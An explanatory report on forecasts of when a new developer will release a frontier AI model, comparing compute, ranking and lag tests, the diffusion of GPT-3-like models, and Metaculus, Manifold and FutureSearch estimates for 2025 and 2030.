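# When Will Another Developer Release a Frontier AI Model? The 2025 and 2030 Estimates

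## What counts as a frontier model and as a new developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the standard in March 2023, and only a few companies have built the leading models since. Forecasters have tried to estimate when another organisation will release a comparable model. The answer matters particularly to regulators, because supervising forty developers requires different staff and rules from supervising four.

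The early estimate for another developer's release of a frontier model is 2025, and the central estimate is 2030. No published forecast appears to give exactly this pair, so the most natural reading is that they are two points in a single forecast. On that reading, a release by 2025 was possible but unlikely, and a release by 2030 is as likely as not. The year 2025 has passed, and whether a release happened by then depends a good deal on which models count as comparable and which developers count as new.

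### Compute, indices and borrowed capability

Developers produce a model in a training run, in which software works through a very large body of text and other data and adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts that data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. People write the totals as powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2.

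Compute is an input to training, and analysts compare the resulting models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Capability indexes, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index, combine many benchmarks into one score per model.

A model's capability does not always reflect what its developer spent on training, partly because developers can build on one another's work. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and other organisations can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Either way, a developer may end up with a capable model without having paid for all the training behind it.

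### Four tests of a comparable model

The simplest test for a frontier model is a fixed compute threshold, measured in FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 1e25, and some analysts use 1e26. Epoch AI, a research organisation with a public database of AI models, estimates that GPT-4 used about 2.1e25 FLOP, and by mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 1e25. That list includes video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, so a model can pass the threshold without being general-purpose.

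Few developers publish their compute. When they disclose the number of parameters and the amount of data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, Epoch calculates compute from those figures. For many other language models, it estimates compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knows. Epoch tested this method by treating each known model in turn as if its compute were unknown. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For example, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, while the actual figure was 1.0e24.

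Errors of that size matter for models close to the threshold, and Epoch lists 22 further models that it cannot rule out. The developer of Inflection-2.5, a borderline case, reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which works out to 8.4e24 FLOP and would fall below the threshold. Epoch entered the model at 1.0e25 anyway because it outperformed Inflection-2, for which the same company had reported 1.0e25. Epoch gives no figure for some much stronger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but judges that they probably passed.

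A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass every year. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 1e26 FLOP in training. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A developer that first reached 1e26 FLOP in 2030 would pass the threshold, but hardly anyone would call its model a frontier model for that reason alone.

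**Compute relative to the largest run.** Measuring each run against the largest one so far removes most of this drift. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts through 2028 of about 7 models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest run, about 15 within one order, and 21 or 22 within one and a half. These numbers are roughly stable from year to year, although their 90% intervals are wide. One company can account for several of these models.

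The result depends heavily on how much smaller than the largest training run a run can be and still count. Some forecasters define a "leading lab" as any organisation that, in the past two years, has carried out a run using at least one hundredth of the compute of the largest run up to that time. A lab keeps this status for two years, even if a competitor makes a far larger run the following month, and then loses it unless it has carried out another qualifying run.

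The forecasting site Metaculus has a narrower category, the "Frontier AI lab". *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) invited users to forecast the number of such labs. Another forecasting site, Manifold, has a copy of a related Metaculus question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, which lists the four labs that met the definition on 28 April 2023: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face were among the labs it lists as qualifying if they used roughly ten times more training compute.

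The cut-off for a "frontier AI lab" was probably one tenth of the largest run, but the evidence is indirect. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved "yes" on 28 May 2024, the same day as Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), which had an explicit threshold of 2.1e24 FLOP, about 10% of GPT-4. The two questions may still have used different definitions. If they used the same one, a lab that fell ten times short of the cut-off in April 2023 had about one hundredth of GPT-4's compute, which is on the edge of the "leading lab" definition. The two similar-sounding labels would then have covered four labs in one case and perhaps eight or more in the other.

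One test of a frontier developer is its model's rank on a capability index, regardless of how the developer achieved that rank. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses a place in the top five in its forecasts for research start-ups, which are companies recently founded by well-known AI researchers to build advanced models (some sources call them "neolabs"). One of them, Thinking Machines, released Inkling, which entered the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 41, thirteenth of roughly a hundred models. A score means little without the version of the index, because Artificial Analysis later rebased it and Inkling now scores about 25. In October 2026 the top five entries scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch.

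Some forecasters set the bar higher. Manifold's *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* requires the lab's model to rank first, alone or tied, or second alone. The judgement rests on user opinion as well as benchmarks. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a participant pointed to its first and second places on several benchmarks. The question's author called R1 a candidate but wanted to see how users rated it, in case DeepSeek had tuned it to the benchmarks.

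Unlike compute, a model's rank depends on what other developers do, so a model can drop from fourth to eighth within weeks without getting any worse. It also matters whether the ranking is of models or developers. If one company holds three of the top five places, the sixth-best model may belong to the fourth-best developer.

**Lag behind the leader** is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching the same level. If the leader's model scores 50 on an index in January and the follower's scores 50 in July, the lag is six months. This measure is closest to what many people mean when they say a company has "caught up", and several near-equal competitors can qualify under it at the same time. But it has no standard cut-off, and a six-month lag is a larger gap in capability when progress is fast.

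A gap in compute translates into a lag in time, because developers learn to get more out of each operation. Epoch AI's *AI progress is about to speed up* uses the high end of Epoch's estimates, in which efficiency doubles every five months. At that rate, a tenfold increase in compute has the same effect as about 17 months of better methods (3.3 doublings). A developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the leader's compute should trail by about that long.

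### How one developer fares

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4e25 FLOP when the largest known training run used 5e26 FLOP. (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) gives about 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in September 2025.) The developer's model ranks ninth on a capability index and matches the leader's score from six months earlier.

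| Test | What it takes to pass | The invented developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute, lower threshold | 1e25 FLOP | 4e25 | Passes |
| Fixed compute, higher threshold | 1e26 FLOP | 4e25 | Fails |
| Within two orders of magnitude of the largest run | 5e24 FLOP | 4e25 | Passes |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | 5e25 FLOP | 4e25 | Fails |
| Rank | Top five | Ninth | Fails |
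| Lag | No customary limit | Six months | Passes at twelve months, fails at three |

The developer is a "leading lab" but, if the one-tenth reading is correct, not a "Frontier AI lab". The largest run used 12.5 times as much compute as the developer's own (1.1 orders of magnitude), which is just over the tenfold limit. The excess is smaller than the typical error in compute estimates based on benchmark scores, so an outside observer could easily misclassify the developer.

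The developer's six-month lag is also shorter than its compute would suggest. At the rate of progress above, a 12.5-fold shortfall in compute corresponds to a lag of about 18 months. The developer must have made up the other year through better methods than the leader's or through distillation, or else the leader got less from its largest run than the size of the run implied. A compute test doesn't account for any of this, which is the main argument for using rank and lag. The argument for a compute test is that an observer can sometimes estimate compute from a company's chips before any model appears, while rank and lag require a model that somebody can evaluate.

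### New and newly founded developers

A new developer is an organisation that has not had a frontier model before. It may be a start-up or a decades-old company with very large revenues that came to this kind of work late. The two face different obstacles, and a forecast for one is of little use in predicting the other. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) covers only labs that become leading labs within two years of their founding, so Amazon would not count even if it built the best model in the world in 2028.

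The Manifold question on top-performing models instead counts every lab as new except OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, "Mixtral" (apparently the French company Mistral, which has a model of that name), and their parents and subsidiaries. A participant objected that the list left out Alibaba, Cohere, Zhipu and others. The author added Nvidia and then froze the list, so Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, counts as a new lab.

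The same participants argued about whether to count a fine-tuned version of another company's open-weight model. The author at first meant to count it. Others pointed out that if the best model in the world were open-weight, dozens of organisations could fine-tune it and share first place because of one company's spending, and the author agreed to exclude such models. Epoch has a similar rule and does not count variants of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as separate models. Neither rule excludes distillation, so a developer that trained its own model largely on a competitor's outputs would still qualify.

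### Released and withheld models

The original question concerns a release, but a model can exist for some time before the public can use it. A developer passes a compute test once it has finished the run, whether or not it releases the model, while an index usually needs access to the model. FutureSearch therefore uses a place in the top five on a recognised index as the standard for developers that release their models, and expert assessment for those that withhold them. Its precedent is Anthropic's Mythos, which outsiders judged from leaks and independent evaluations while it was unreleased.

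The choice of which event counts as a model's arrival can move the date by a year or more. A start-up might finish training a model in November 2029, give a few selected customers access in summer 2030 and release it to the public in February 2031. Forecasters could defend any of those three years as the year it arrived, but if only a public release counts, the start-up missed 2030.

### Early and central estimates

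A forecast of a date spreads probability over many years, so "2025" and "2030" can both come from the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster, writing some years before 2025, gives a 10% chance that a new developer will release a frontier model by the end of that year, and a chance of about 11% in each later year if it hasn't happened yet. The cumulative probability then rises to 20% by the end of 2026, 29% by 2027, 37% by 2028, 44% by 2029 and 50% by 2030. In this example, 2025 is the early estimate and 2030 is the central estimate, or median. A quarter of the probability lies beyond 2036.

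For the Metaculus question about a Chinese model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute, the median forecast among 14 forecasters was 3 July 2024. The lower quartile, the date by which they gave the event a 25% chance of happening, was 29 February, and the upper quartile was 5 November. The question resolved on 28 May, between the lower quartile and the median.

Someone who says 2025 and someone who says 2030 may therefore hold the same view. They disagree only if both dates are medians or if they have different tests in mind. A 2025 without a release doesn't refute the hypothetical forecaster, who thought that outcome 90% likely, but the same yearly chances then put the median in late 2031, about a year later than before.

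## The case for 2025

In spring 2023, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a forecaster could reasonably have expected another developer to match it by about 2025. The argument has five premises:

- Developers largely know how to build such a model, because the leaders have published most of their methods.
- A visible success attracts money to competitors.
- A company with enough money can buy or rent the chips.
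- Experienced staff move between companies and take their knowledge with them.
- Other developers matched earlier models within about two years.

The 2025 estimate is based on how long rivals took to match earlier models. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. A stronger rival model appeared after 7 months, and a roughly equal, openly released one after 23 months. The same intervals after GPT-4's release in March 2023 end in October 2023 and February 2025, when xAI, a new developer, released Grok-3.

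### How GPT-3-like models spread

Most of the evidence comes from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which the think tank Rethink Priorities published in December 2022. It examines nine language models in detail, including GPT-3. Seven are "GPT-3-like", which Cottier defines as having learned to predict text, using all parameters on every piece of text, and taking at least 1e23 FLOP to train. GPT-3 took about 3.1e23 FLOP, so a model could qualify with a third as much compute. The other two, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, fell below the compute threshold, but Cottier included them because they looked like failed attempts to build a GPT-3-like model.

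He also surveyed the field more widely and found 13 models that met the definition by September 2022. These are some of them:

| Model | Developer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Trained by December 2020, published December 2021 |
| HyperClova | Naver, a South Korean internet company | May 2021 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | August 2021 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, a Chinese technology company | October 2021 |
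| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, with the start-up Zhipu | August 2022 |

The seven-month figure is based on Gopher, which clearly outperformed GPT-3. DeepMind did not announce Gopher until a year after training it, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Measured by announcement dates, DeepMind's lag would have appeared to be 19 months.

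The 23-month figure is less secure. Cottier counted OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because it was only about 2% less accurate on average over 14 benchmarks, which just met his limit. Practitioners complained that it was much worse in practice, and in January 2023 he accepted that it was very likely significantly worse overall. Correcting this may not move the date far, because GLM-130B, which he thought was probably better than GPT-3, came out only three months after OPT-175B, although its developers also required people to apply for access. Counting from GPT-4's release, the resulting interval of about 26 months would still end in 2025.

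Developers and users obtained these models by three main routes. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and trains a comparable or better model. In replication, a developer trains a model from scratch with an identical design and comes within 2% of the original's performance. In open publication, a model's developer lets others download it.

Incremental research produced all nine of the GPT-3-like models that came between GPT-3 and OPT-175B, and none of their developers made the parameters widely available. After May 2022, open publication became the most common way to obtain such a model, since hundreds or thousands of researchers could download OPT-175B and only about ten developers had built anything similar. This greatly increased access but did not increase the number of developers, because downloading a model does not show that a researcher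 could train one.

### Compute as the main obstacle

Cottier concluded that access to compute was what held most developers back, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right expertise. For an average project, he estimated that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries (with a 90% range of 3 to 81). It cost about 31 times as much as collecting GPT-3's training text. His estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with 90% ranges in brackets, show how quickly the cost of reaching a given level fell:

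| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100 that OpenAI used. Google's cloud service rented out the two chips at similar prices.

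Better methods can reduce the cost further. A common approximation for training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15e23 FLOP. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers published formulas, known as the Hoffmann scaling laws, which implied that GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a smaller model on more text. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should predict text as well as GPT-3 did with a third of the compute, or 1.05e23 FLOP.

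Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat this as a general pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given performance, so more organisations can afford it over time. They call this the access effect. The effect is a good reason to expect many developers to reach GPT-4's level eventually, but the leaders can use the same chips and algorithms to build something better.

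Cottier made a rough forecast on this basis. About ten developers had built models like GPT-3 by August 2022. With the cost down by a factor of three, he expected around 100 more to do so by August 2024 if expertise were no barrier, and around 20 after accounting for the expertise required. A model like GPT-3 would be far behind the frontier by then.

### What publication and publicity contributed

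The history of EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, shows how far a group could get with published methods and very little money. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), the collective began in July 2020 to build a publicly available replication of GPT-3. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, was the largest publicly available English language model when it came out in February 2022. But it had 20 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and performed significantly worse. CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided the compute for free.

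EleutherAI relied heavily on what others had published. In all nine of Cottier's case studies, the developer had disclosed the model's design, training process and hyperparameters (the settings engineers choose before training starts). He estimated that knowing the hyperparameters saves a replicator about 8% of the total compute cost. Developers were less willing to publish their training code. Cottier thought that if the code for GPT-3 had been public, EleutherAI would have finished two months sooner (with a range of one to six months) and Meta two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). The lack of a ready-made dataset delayed EleutherAI by about another four weeks.

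These time savings are small compared with a two-year lag, and smallest for the well-funded company. Cottier was 90% confident that publishing code a year or more late would speed up the top developers' next models by at most a month, because they already had their own code.

The news that GPT-3 worked had a larger effect. Cottier ranked publicity about its capabilities first among the factors that sped up other projects, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they weren't convinced that very large language models would be so useful. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

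### Why money matters most

The case for 2025 depends most on the premise that a visible success attracts investment. Compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3, and companies can buy compute. Money can also make up for a lack of expertise, at least partly. Cottier estimated that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 with a compute budget of about $2 million would have taken the staff and hardware of one of the top three to seven labs. By the same estimate, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it with about $10 million, because they could afford to train less efficiently and fail more often.

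Image generators are a useful comparison because the capability spread quickly when training was cheap. Small organisations matched OpenAI's DALL-E 2 much faster than anyone openly matched GPT-3. One of their models, Stable Diffusion, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute, and its developers had newer chips. By a rough calculation, it was about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3.

Developers of GPT-3-like models also had funding. AI21 Labs had raised $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo. French state agencies gave computing time worth an estimated $3.4 million to BLOOM, an open model whose development Hugging Face led, and Zhipu paid for the computing behind GLM-130B. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, working alone or with a university or state body.

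GPT-4 used about 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, if Epoch AI's estimate is right. If OPT-175B took roughly as much compute as GPT-3, a final training run of GPT-4's size would have cost around $115 million at the price Meta paid. Large technology companies could easily afford that in 2023, but a start-up needed investors who believed the resulting model would be worth having, and GPT-4 was the best evidence that it would be.

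Staff moves between companies also support the argument, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019, and DeepMind began scaling up language models soon afterwards, before GPT-3 was public. Some of the people who built GPT-3 later joined Anthropic, and one reader of Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after the company started. If so, experienced people with funding needed far less than two years to match it.

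### Whether GPT-4 would spread in the same way

Cottier warned against reading too much into these cases. He thought DeepMind had caught up unusually fast, given how large a step GPT-3 was in compute and engineering, and he expected future leading models to be at least as hard to replicate. He was 70% confident that the top three developers would publish less, to protect their commercial advantage and to prevent misuse. He had low to medium confidence in his predictions about how later models would spread, because they rested on a few cases from a single field and on estimates that were often uncertain by a factor of ten.

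His forecasts nevertheless allowed for a new developer by 2025. He gave a 70% chance that, over the next five years, at least one developer willing to share its models could match the best language models within a year. After that, he thought this source of open models would more likely than not shrink substantially. The leaders might get too far ahead for anyone to replicate their work, or the developers that kept up might decide that sharing such powerful models was too dangerous.

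One reply to the more pessimistic reading of the GPT-3 record is that several groups could have built an equivalent but chose not to. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources even before OpenAI did it, but that it might not have been a priority. Google's PaLM arrived almost two years after GPT-3, a delay Cottier attributed more to a lack of interest than to a lack of ability. He knew of only two projects that had explicitly set out to replicate GPT-3 and pursued no lesser goal, and he counted only Meta's as a success.

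On this view, the 23-month lag partly reflects how long others took to become interested. After GPT-4, everyone in the industry knew that large language models were useful, so the next lag could have been shorter. This argument works well for companies like Google and Meta, which already had the staff and computing power, but less well for everyone else. Many organisations could pay to use OpenAI's model through its servers, which gave them a reason not to build their own, however impressed they were.

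### Forecasts from Metaculus

Several Metaculus questions from May 2023 covered the prospects for new labs. One, by dschwarz and colleagues, was about the number of "Frontier AI labs" at the end of 2025. It opened on 17 May, a few weeks after the count had stood at four. The Metaculus estimate was 5.28 labs in June 2025, 5.56 in September and 6 in November, when the range was 4.64 to 8.06. Six labs would be a net gain of about two in 32 months. But forecasters could already see most of the models in question by mid-2025, so these estimates reflect how they applied the definition more than any foresight about 2025.

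The question by dschwarz and will_aldred on whether there would be a Frontier AI lab in China by the end of 2025 opened on 30 May 2023. The Metaculus community forecast was 83%, from 136 forecasters, and the question resolved "yes" after a year. A similar question by PeterWildeford (2023), *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?*, covered any non-democratic country and resolved faster. It opened on 2 May 2023 and resolved "yes" on 6 September, with the community at 85%. If the two questions used the same definition, the first lab to qualify was in a non-democratic country other than China.

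Both results favour an early date only if the test is lenient. If a tenth of the largest training run's compute was enough, a lab could qualify without matching GPT-4.

Forecasters expected less of newly founded labs. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40.8% chance that, before 2030, at most one new lab would become a leading lab within two years of its founding, and a 44.9% chance that two or three would. Only 33 people had made a forecast. These forecasts suggest that an established company with money to spend was a more likely candidate for 2025 than a start-up.

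## The case for 2030 or later

By 2026, several well-known researchers had founded start-ups with very large budgets, so forecasters could estimate a date for each company instead of relying on how GPT-3 had spread. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* does this for six of them, and all six median estimates fall after 2030.

| Start-up | Led by | Founded | Median date of first frontier model | 80% range |
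|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever | June 2024 | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | March 2024 | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | February 2025 | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Late 2025 | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean | August 2026 | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
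| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Late 2025 | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. SSI, for example, has a 10% chance of having a frontier model before November 2027 and a 10% chance of not having one by July 2039. If a range ends in "never", the company has at least a 10% chance of never having a frontier model.

### What the forecasts measure

FutureSearch's test requires a model to rank in the top five of a recognised index, or relies on expert assessment if the model is unreleased. The ranking requirement is demanding, partly because Artificial Analysis lists a model several times, once for each level of reasoning effort. According to FutureSearch's *Will any Thinking Machines Lab model rank in the top 10* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held three of the top five places in November 2026, and three companies held all of the top ten.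 The tenth-place score was 55.3. Meta scored 50.1 and xAI 35.5, so two much larger companies would also have failed the test.

The dates come from FutureSearch's forecasting software, which searches the web, writes a rationale with citations and returns five percentiles. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes such systems as ordinary frontier models, usually ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that takes them through a long research process. FutureSearch sells these forecasts cheaply, and its price list includes a batch of 116 forecasts about start-up valuations for $9.

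The exact months don't deserve much weight. Around August 2026, FutureSearch had a median of early 2029 for SSI, about two years before the later figure, and that forecast already accounted for SSI's large deal with the chipmaker Nvidia. FutureSearch also has a stake in the debate because it co-wrote the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years.

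In a related forecast, FutureSearch expected Reflection to release its first flagship model on 25 January 2027, with an 80% range starting in mid-October 2026. Reflection released it on 16 October, at the very start of that range. The forecast was too late, though this is only one result.

### Why the medians are so late

The start-ups have to catch competitors that are still improving. Reflection's model scored 30 on the Artificial Analysis index when the fifth-place model scored 54, and FutureSearch observes that first models from new labs almost never top the overall ranking. Thinking Machines expects a very large cluster of Nvidia chips in early 2027, but getting the site running and then training and refining a model would probably take until late that year. The leaders will have improved further by then. FutureSearch gives the company a 5% chance of reaching even the top ten before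 2028.

Ineffable, AMI and Discovery Loop have the latest medians. Ineffable and AMI reject the approach behind today's leading models, so it may be many years before an index can measure what they build. Discovery Loop wants to automate machine-learning experiments and may use other companies' models instead of building its own.

The chance of "never" comes largely from ordinary business outcomes. FutureSearch thinks a larger company might buy a start-up and end its independent attempt, or the start-up might settle for a narrower product. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it.

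### The chance that one of the six arrives by 2030

Six medians after 2030 don't mean that all six companies will probably miss 2030. Each has some chance of arriving early, and the chances add up. Suppose that each company's probability rises evenly between the percentiles FutureSearch gives. By the end of 2030 it would then be:

| Start-up | Chance of a frontier model by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
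| SSI | 47% |
| Reflection AI | 40% |
| Thinking Machines | 38% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 18% |
| Discovery Loop | 17% |
| AMI Labs | 11% |

If the six outcomes were independent, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.53 × 0.60 × 0.62 × 0.82 × 0.83 × 0.89, or about 12%, and the chance of at least one success would be about 88%.

That is too high, because the outcomes are not independent. If the leaders speed up, all six start-ups fall further behind, and if investors lose interest in AI, several could run out of money together. The forecasts may also share an error. As the last step in each forecast, FutureSearch moved the dates later, by a few months for SSI and several years for Discovery Loop, because of obstacles that all challengers face. If that adjustment is wrong, all six dates are wrong in the same direction.

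At the opposite extreme, the outcomes could be so closely linked that no other start-up succeeds by 2030 unless SSI does too. The chance of at least one success would then equal SSI's, 47%. The true figure should lie between 47% and 88%.

If the outcomes are independent, the median date for the first arrival is early 2029, counting only SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines. If they are completely linked, the median is April 2031. A central estimate of 2030 for the first of these start-ups is therefore consistent with FutureSearch's forecasts, even though no single company has a median that early.

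### Safe Superintelligence's policy of releasing nothing

SSI has the earliest median, but it could have a frontier model for years without releasing it. Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, they promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, and no releases before it.

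They have kept to this so far. In August 2026 there was a rumour, from the investor Gavin Baker on a podcast, that SSI would launch a model that month, but it did not. FutureSearch then cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 8%. On 14 November, FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) put the chance at 5%. By then the company had gone 29 months without publishing a model, a paper or a demonstration.

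FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) gives a 38% chance that SSI will have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028 and a 29% chance that its first release by then will be a paper or demonstration. That leaves about a third for a first release that customers could use, such as a hosted model, which need not be near the frontier. Sutskever has softened his position a little, saying in late 2025 that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release.

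Outsiders would probably learn of a frontier model at SSI through leaks and expert assessments, as they did with Anthropic's Mythos. FutureSearch thinks the company's secrecy could delay that recognition for years. April 2031 is therefore an estimate of when experts can establish that the model exists, and a public release could come later or never. Leaving SSI out of the calculation lowers the chance of at least one success by the end of 2030 to between 40% and 77%.

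### Why Metaculus and Manifold give different answers

The Metaculus question about labs that become leading labs within two years of their founding also seems to favour a late date. In June 2026, the forecasts listed beside Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other* included 49.8% for at most one such lab before 2030, 32.9% for two or three and 11.9% for four or five. The most likely answer had changed to "0 or 1" since November 2025, but only 41 people had made a forecast, so a few new forecasters could have caused the change.

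However, these figures also imply a 50% chance that at least two labs will manage it, which is far more optimistic than FutureSearch's forecast. SSI's two years ended in June 2026. Discovery Loop, the youngest of the six, has until August 2028, ten months before FutureSearch's 10th percentile. Each of the six therefore has less than a 10% chance of qualifying in time under FutureSearch's test.

The likely explanation is a looser test. If a model needs only one hundredth of the compute used in the largest training run, a well-funded start-up could qualify with a single big run, even if the resulting model were mediocre.

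Manifold users were even more optimistic. On 9 January 2025, they gave a 60% chance that a new lab would have a top-performing model before 2028. After DeepSeek released R1, their estimate rose to 75% on 22 February and 90% on 11 April. Manifold uses play money, and the question had only 48 traders.

| Forecast | Who can qualify | What they have to do | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
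| FutureSearch | Six named start-ups | Reach the top five, or be judged equivalent if unreleased | End of 2030 | 11% to 47% each, by the calculation above |
| Metaculus | Labs less than two years old | Probably a hundredth of the largest run's compute | Before 2030 | 50% for two or more labs |
| Manifold | Any organisation outside a fixed list | Rank first, or second alone | Before 2028 | 90% in April 2025 |

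The Manifold question requires a higher rank than FutureSearch and sets an earlier deadline, so its 90% makes sense only because many more organisations can qualify, most importantly DeepSeek and Alibaba, which count as new. The Manifold price and the FutureSearch dates are weak evidence against each other, because DeepSeek could meet the Manifold question's criteria without any effect on the six start-ups.

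The 90% was also a judgement about early 2025. In November 2026 all the companies in the Artificial Analysis top ten were on Manifold's list of established developers. One Manifold participant had argued that training a leading model takes a lot of money and a strong motive, and suggested a national government as the most likely newcomer.

### How the leaders' advantage could compound

FutureSearch's essay also claims that OpenAI or Anthropic will have built superintelligence before any of the six has anything serious, which is a stronger claim than its medians. It argues that investors in these start-ups are in effect betting against recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

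The leaders' advantage could compound well before then. A developer uses its best model to write code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work further. A competitor with a weaker model gets less help, so it would fall further behind every year even with the same staff and budget.

Suppose a start-up is one year behind the leader, measured at the industry's former rate of progress. The leader now progresses at twice that rate.

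| The start-up's rate of progress | Gap after two years, at the former rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 years |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2 years |
| Twice as fast | 1 year |

In the last case, the capability gap stays the same but the leader now covers it in six months, so the start-up's lag shrinks. Whether the leaders' advantage compounds therefore depends on how much of the speed-up their competitors can share.

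Competitors can share some of this advantage by paying to use the leaders' public models. But they can't use models the leaders keep to themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic trained three such models between July and October 2026. Anthropic has also introduced defences that greatly reduce the data smaller labs can use for distillation.

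FutureSearch had made a similar argument in early 2026 in *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, which ranked five companies on models, data, compute, talent and the automation of research. Google had the best average, but FutureSearch chose Anthropic to lead by the end of the year because it ranked first on talent and automation, even though it ranked last on data and compute. If talent and automation do matter most, a start-up with brilliant staff and few chips has some reason for hope, provided it can build good research tools before the leaders get too far ahead.

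### Evidence from Anthropic

Most of the direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported an index in which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

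A model can take over a quarter of the work without making the whole process much faster, and Anthropic at first found that its pace had not doubled. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is two years of progress in one year. In its August risk report, Anthropic again estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two.

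Outsiders had reasons to doubt the company's measurements. METR (2026), a review by an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey and counting a missing answer as a negative one. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced that coding tools had more than doubled a researcher's output. But he had to assume that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him.

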